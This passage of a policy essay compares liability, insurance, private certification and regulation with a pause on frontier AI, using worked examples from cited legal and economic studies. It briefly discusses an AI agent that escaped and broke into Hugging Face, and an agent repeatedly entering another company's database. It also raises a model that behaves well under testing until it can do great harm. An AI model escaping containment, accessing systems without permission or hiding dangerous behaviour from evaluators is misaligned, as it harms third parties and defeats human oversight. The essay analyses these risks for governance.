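Insurers sell some cover for AI, mostly to businesses that use it. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from malfunctioning chatbots in 2025. Other insurers have moved to limit their cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for the policies that protect companies' directors and professional staff.

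According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November that an AI disaster could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. If Anthropic is right, a law requiring full insurance for such disasters would in effect pause AI development.

An insurance exclusion by itself may increase or reduce safety. It leaves the loss with the developer, which gives a solvent company more reason to be careful, but it also gives insurers no reason to inspect the developer's work.

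### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else pays for their accidents. It therefore reduces harm overall only if insurers' discounts, inspections and conditions more than make up for this. Trout calls such a reduction a "net regulatory effect".

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, and a $20 million safety measure would cut that chance to 0.7%. The measure is worth buying because it prevents $30 million of expected harm a year, but the developer has less reason to buy it if someone else would pay for the accident.

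| Developer's position | What it saves by buying the measure | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, and able to pay $10 billion | $30 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $1 billion | $3 million | No |
| Insured at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Insured, and the insurer checks for the measure and discounts the premium | $30 million | Yes |

Here, insurance can make only the developer with $1 billion more careful. The richer developer would have bought the measure anyway, so even an excellent insurer could at best avoid making it less careful. Trout therefore begins by asking what is wrong with an uninsured company's incentives. In frontier AI, Trout points to the race for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that helps rivals who didn't pay for it.

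Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, and least with small risks and harm to customers, because customers can already leave an unsafe product. The chatbot suits may not influence the race much, because they also add pressure where the market already applies some. A developer loses few customers over an attack on an outsider such as Hugging Face.

Insurers have a mixed record with catastrophes. Trout studies how they price four kinds, and the markets developed quite differently.

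| Risk | What insurers did | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Pooled their cover and sent engineers to inspect plants | Probably reduced it |
| Cyberattacks | Sold cover cheaply, then demanded better security after ransomware losses around 2020 | Helped some customers, but late |
| Terrorism | Withdrew much of their cover after September 2001, until the US government agreed in 2002 to share losses | Mostly spread the cost |
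| Pandemics | Added exclusions for viruses after the SARS outbreak of 2003 | Little, as they had left much of the risk uninsured |

Cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that insurers will make AI safer. Insurers competing for a growing market had reason to accept customers with weak security, and they tightened their requirements only after expensive losses. Critics of regulation by insurance also point to insurers that encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information to avoid liability.

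Competition also discourages insurers from paying for safety research. Suppose a $30 million project would prevent $100 million of claims across the industry. If five insurers share the market equally, each would save only $20 million, so none would fund the project alone. An insurer that covered the whole market would save the full $100 million and would fund the project.

This helps explain why Trout prefers a single specialised insurer. Under Trout's plan, a developer couldn't meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because only the developer's own money would back the policy. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a stake in the argument, though the company didn't fund the research.

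How insurers set premiums matters to people who want a pause. A discount for better monitoring makes each training run safer, but only a premium that rises with every run gives the developer a direct reason to train less.

### Legal protection for certified developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could choose to join one and meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In exchange, victims couldn't sue it in tort when a customer misused its models, for example to commit fraud or a cyberattack.

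Ball, writing before he joined OpenAI, argues that government agencies adapt too slowly and that competing private bodies could try out different rules. These bodies would certify whole companies instead of single models, so they could examine research practices and models that a developer uses only internally. Ball notes that earlier rules based on a model's size failed to cover some of the first reasoning models. A private body could also pass safety information between developers who might risk an antitrust case if they shared it directly.

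Certification would apparently not have protected OpenAI from liability for the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer was involved. The states' consumer-protection suits could also continue, because Ball would protect developers only from tort claims.

The bargain could still make racing more attractive. In the earlier example with damages of 1,000, liability was enough to make both developers pause. If customers' misuse caused half the danger and the developers no longer had to pay for that half, racing alone would be worth 30 instead of −20. Pausing together would still be worth 40, but racing would again be better if the other developer raced, so each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too. If misuse caused more than 60% of the danger, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

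That calculation assumes that certification doesn't make anyone safer. Strict certifiers could reduce the danger enough to justify the protection, or refuse to certify a developer that trained too fast. But developers would choose their certifier, and a body that asked them to slow down could lose them to one that didn't. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom. They would have to be strong, because a developer that disliked every certifier could go without certification and risk being sued without the protection.

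## Comparing a pause with liability and regulation

Ball's certifiers would set rules in advance and take away some of the victims' right to sue afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares rules and lawsuits on four tests: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that societies mostly choose sensibly when they leave ordinary accidents to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. These tests give mixed results for frontier AI, because developers know the most about the risk, which favors liability, but couldn't pay for the worst harms, which favors regulation.

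### Shavell's four tests

Liability works well when a company knows more than the government about a danger, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. That fits frontier AI fairly well, since most of the expertise is at the developers, as Weil argues in the AXRP interview. Regulators can make companies adopt established precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no rule requires.

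Liability also gives a developer a reason not to look for dangers. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing the harm they may have caused. Every industry has this problem, but in frontier AI the public depends on developers to discover the dangers. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate an accident or to hire independent investigators, but he doubts that this would be enough.

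The second test, ability to pay, favours regulation, because no developer could pay the damages for a million deaths. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer may become more reckless after an accident if it expects to go bankrupt. A company that has $5 billion and expects to owe $20 billion will lose everything unless it earns another $15 billion before the verdict. A second accident would cost it almost nothing extra, so developing AI even faster could be its best chance of survival.

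A company can also avoid paying if victims can't identify it, can't prove their case or have no legal claim. Weil expects AI injuries to be easier to trace than the effects of pollution, because a particular system usually causes them. But Ramakrishnan explains that if an agent keeps entering another company's database without damaging anything, that company may have no tort claim for what it spends on investigating and protecting itself. Hugging Face might be unable to recover part of its loss for this reason.

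Victims may also struggle to find expert witnesses, because many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. Ramakrishnan would let a case reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when the model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

The last test is administrative cost. Courts cost little until somebody gets hurt, whereas a regulator has to write and enforce rules even if nothing goes wrong. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* therefore favours lawsuits for very unlikely accidents, but regulation when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. An AI catastrophe could be both unlikely and too large for the company responsible to pay for. Administrative cost probably shouldn't decide the matter, though, because there are only a few frontier developers to supervise and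 they already spend tens of billions of dollars on chips.

### Why rules and lawsuits can work better together

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put most of this comparison into a formula. A company spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The best choice for society minimises

x + p(x) × h

where h is the harm an accident would do. A company that faces only liability minimises

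x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is what the company owns. It takes too little care if it might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay the full damages. A regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous.

As an illustration, suppose the chance of an accident is 1/(1 + x), with x in millions of dollars. An accident at one developer would do $100 million of harm, and an accident at the other would do $4.9 billion. Both can pay, but victims sue only a quarter of the time.

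| Policy | Safer developer spends | More dangerous developer spends | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $9 million | $69 million | $158 million |
| One standard for both | $49 million | $49 million | $198 million |
| Liability alone | $4 million | $34 million | $198 million |
| Liability plus a minimum standard | $9 million | $34 million | $193 million |

Combining liability with regulation is slightly better than either policy alone. Liability makes the dangerous developer spend $34 million, so the regulator can lower the standard from $49 million to $9 million and stop overburdening the safer developer. But if the dangerous developer had only $400 million in assets, liability would make it spend $9 million. The best standard would then return to $49 million, and liability would add no benefit.

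This is a good argument for using both liability and regulation when developers can pay for the accidents they cause. For catastrophes far beyond their means, the model implies that regulation alone is better. Courts sometimes decide that a regulatory scheme replaces the right to sue, so Weil wants any AI safety law to include a clause that preserves that right.

### Two more tests for a pause

In Shavell's terms, a pause is an extreme safety standard that applies to every developer. Officials need to know that a model is too dangerous to build yet and where to set the limit, but not how to make the model safe. Careful developers have to stop along with careless ones.

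Shavell's tests don't consider who must agree first, which often decides whether a pause is possible. A court can award a victim damages under existing law, and a legislature can regulate its own developers or widen their liability without other governments' agreement. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold the industry liable. A lasting pause, by contrast, requires agreement between at least the United States and China.

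The measures also differ in whether they act before anyone gets hurt. A pause does, and so does regulation if officials have thought of the right rule. Liability does so only if developers fear the damages or have to buy insurance in advance. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued for building on tort law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging, and that regulation in advance is "urgently required".

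### Three cases

| Case and stage | Pause | Advance regulation | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped agent, before the test | Prevents it only if the limit covers that model or test | Can require secure test systems and monitoring | Gives the developer a reason to pay for containment |
| Escaped agent, after limited damage | Can stop similar work at rival developers | Officials can order repairs and change the rules | Victims can sue, with punitive damages under Weil's plan |
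| Sudden catastrophe, before release | Delays the model if it is above the limit | Blocks the model if tests reveal the danger | Deters weakly, unless insurance is compulsory |
| Sudden catastrophe, afterwards | Too late | Too late, except to prevent another | Nobody can pay, or nobody is left to sue |
| Secret foreign state programme, before discovery | Inspectors and spies look for it | Chip export controls may slow it | Has almost no effect |
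| Secret foreign state programme, after discovery | Other members can impose sanctions or resume their own work | Governments can tighten export controls | Immunity usually blocks a suit |

Liability is most useful against an escaped agent that does limited damage. If OpenAI had expected to pay heavily for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, it would have had more reason to monitor all its training runs. A regulator could have required that monitoring, but only if somebody in government had known OpenAI lacked it. A pause on new training would not have affected existing models unless it also covered testing. After the accident, a coordinated pause could have stopped similar work at other companies, which a lawsuit against only OpenAI could not do.

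The best argument for a pause is that a catastrophe could come suddenly, with no near miss beforehand. A model that behaves well until it can do enormous harm would probably pass a regulator's tests. An insurer would rely on much the same tests and have no earlier claims to learn from. Officials can impose a pause without identifying the dangerous model, as long as they set the limit low enough to cover it. A pause only delays the danger, so the parties have to use the time to learn how to detect or prevent such behaviour.

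None of the three instruments deals well with a secret programme run by a foreign government. Domestic regulation and liability could help the programme by slowing its competitors, as could a pause that only one country observed. Under a treaty, inspectors at least have a starting point, and members know in advance what response to expect. But the Scher draft allows China and the United States to refuse inspections, and the main punishment for either is a renewed race.

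### The limits Weil concedes

In *The limits of liability*, Weil points out that safety research is a public good, because many developers can use the same discovery and it is hard to stop rivals from copying it. Liability rewards a developer for reducing its own expected damages but not other developers', so companies would still do too little safety research. Weil suggests funding more of it through prizes, subsidies and private philanthropy.

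Liability also doesn't hold a developer responsible for making its rivals race. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up. OpenAI then feels pressure to hurry, takes less care and releases a system that hurts somebody. The victim could sue OpenAI but realistically not Meta, because Meta's connection to the injury is too indirect. This is a large gap in using liability to replace a pause, since speeding up rivals is one of the main ways a developer adds to the danger. Weil accepts that governments may need to regulate the release of open-weight models, coordinate internationally and perhaps grant antitrust exemptions.

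Governments are even harder to influence through damages. Many are immune from lawsuits by default, and officials care more about political consequences than about damages that taxpayers would pay. If a government nationalised its leading developers, liability would lose most of its effect, though so would most ordinary regulation. For governments that use AI, Weil suggests "law-following AI", systems designed to obey the law even when the person in charge orders them to break it.

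### Moving abroad, and collecting the money

Any country that acts alone also risks regulatory arbitrage, in which developers move to places with weaker rules. A training ban no longer binds a developer that leaves, but liability law still can. For example, a developer that moved from California to a more lenient country could still owe damages for injuring Californians.

Damages are difficult to collect when a developer keeps its assets abroad. Suppose an American court awards $5 billion against a developer with $1 billion of property in the United States. The victims can seize that property, but for the other $4 billion they need a foreign court to enforce the judgment. A developer that expects this has a reason to keep its assets elsewhere. If it has American customers, it can't keep everything out of reach, because a court can also seize what they pay. A developer that sells nothing in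 the United States, or gives its model away, has much less that an American court can take.

Weil proposes a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China could agree on one. Such a treaty would still require coordination, but less than a pause would. Neither government would have to stop developing AI or admit inspectors to its data centres, and both could easily see whether a court had honoured a judgment. If one country refused to enforce a judgment, the other could refuse in the next case. Under a pause, a country would instead have to respond to a violation by resuming AI development in time to keep up.

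The punitive damages Weil proposes would be the hardest part to include in a treaty. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, a treaty on enforcing foreign judgments, lets courts refuse to enforce damages that don't compensate for an actual loss. A Chinese court would have even more reason to refuse if an American jury had awarded billions for a catastrophe that never happened. A treaty that covered only compensation would be easier to agree on, but it would leave out the awards meant to deter catastrophes.

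*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers how to compensate victims when AI harm crosses borders. In its example, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the clearer defendant, while the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Nuclear treaties avoid such disputes by making the plant's operator responsible for all the damage. Doing the same in AI could put the whole burden on a start-up that can't pay, or on a developer that can't control how others use its model.

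The paper also looks at the international scheme that compensated people injured by Covid-19 vaccines without requiring proof of fault. A similar fund could help victims in countries with weak courts or little insurance. But vaccines were a public response to an emergency, whereas private companies build most AI for profit. If governments financed the fund, the public could end up paying for harm from products that companies profit from.

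The nuclear treaties didn't cover every country either. Until the late 1980s the two main systems operated separately, so an accident in a country under one didn't necessarily create liability for damage in a country under the other. China belonged to neither. According to the paper, rivalry between the United States and China is likely to make a similar system for AI difficult, and the paper proposes no specific institution. That caution seems justified, although a few willing countries could start a compensation fund without the others, which they couldn't do with a lasting pause.

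### Using the instruments together

Introducing liability while governments negotiate a treaty could make the treaty easier to sustain. In the earlier example where each developer would lose only 100 in a catastrophe, damages of 500 would make each prefer to pause if it was at least 55% confident that the other would too. Inspectors could provide that confidence, and the treaty could then work with lighter penalties. But liability could also make inspection harder, because developers' lawyers may want to keep quiet about accidents that inspectors need them to disclose.

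A government could also use damages to enforce a pause among its own developers. In the same example without liability, an expected penalty above 42 for breaking the pause makes pausing the better choice whatever the other developer does. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 84. A developer that owns 300 could pay that, but it could not pay damages charged only after a catastrophe, which would have to exceed 700.

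The penalty for breaching a pause can be smaller than the liability for a catastrophe, because a breach is much more likely to be caught by inspectors than to cause a catastrophe. Courts must still be able to make the developer pay, and they might not be able to if it has won a race for superintelligence. The penalty would also have to be set by statute, because a contract among developers would raise antitrust problems.

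A statutory pause would also help victims. American courts can treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself, so someone injured by a banned model might not have to show what a careful developer would have done.

Another proposal from Ramakrishnan could strengthen unilateral restraint. A developer would owe extra damages or penalties, and its directors would be personally liable, if it caused a catastrophe that a comparable company's precaution would plausibly have prevented. One company's new safeguard would put legal pressure on its rivals to copy it. It is doubtful that Anthropic's 14-day wait would count, because a victim would have to show that waiting two weeks could have prevented the disaster. Developers might also hesitate to try a safeguard they could later be punished for abandoning.

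The most natural division uses liability for risks that developers and insurers can cover, and a pause for models that could do far more damage or might give no warning. Weil's insurance requirement could separate the two, since it amounts to a pause for any developer that can't get enough coverage. One country could impose the requirement on its own developers immediately, but keeping it in place for years would give foreign rivals time to catch up.

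### Would liability do too little, or too much?

People who want a pause can object that better incentives don't prevent honest mistakes. A developer might take every precaution and release a model that everyone thought safe, and the model could still kill everybody. Weil accepts this. He told AXRP that only an outright ban on certain systems would solve that problem, but that enforcing one worldwide would be extremely hard, whereas liability is "a much easier lift".

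That is a good reason to adopt liability first, but not to stop there. How much liability helps depends on why a catastrophe would happen. If the main danger is that developers knowingly take risky shortcuts, liability could prevent much of it. If even careful developers can't recognise a fatal model, as Nate Soares fears, liability helps only if they or their insurers decide to wait because of the uncertainty.

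Other critics fear that liability would slow useful AI. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market or trying something new. When an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company, they would have the government set safety standards in advance. A company that met the standards would face less liability, or sometimes none.

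An AI system might bring its developer $10 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and cause $12 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $18 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $2 billion and would abandon the project. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it takes more account of such benefits to others. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise useful projects directly. In this case, a $3 billion subsidy would be enough to make the project worthwhile for the developer.

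Subsidies would preserve the incentive to reduce harm, but officials would have to identify the useful projects. The argument for reducing liability is also weaker for catastrophic risks. If the same system caused $35 billion of expected harm, society would suffer a net loss of $5 billion, but a developer that didn't have to pay for the harm would still build it.

LawAI reports a more practical objection from Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas. He argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers, and that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to apply such rules consistently. A single federal standard would address the patchwork, and limiting strict liability to frontier models would spare most small companies, but neither change would make juries better at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.
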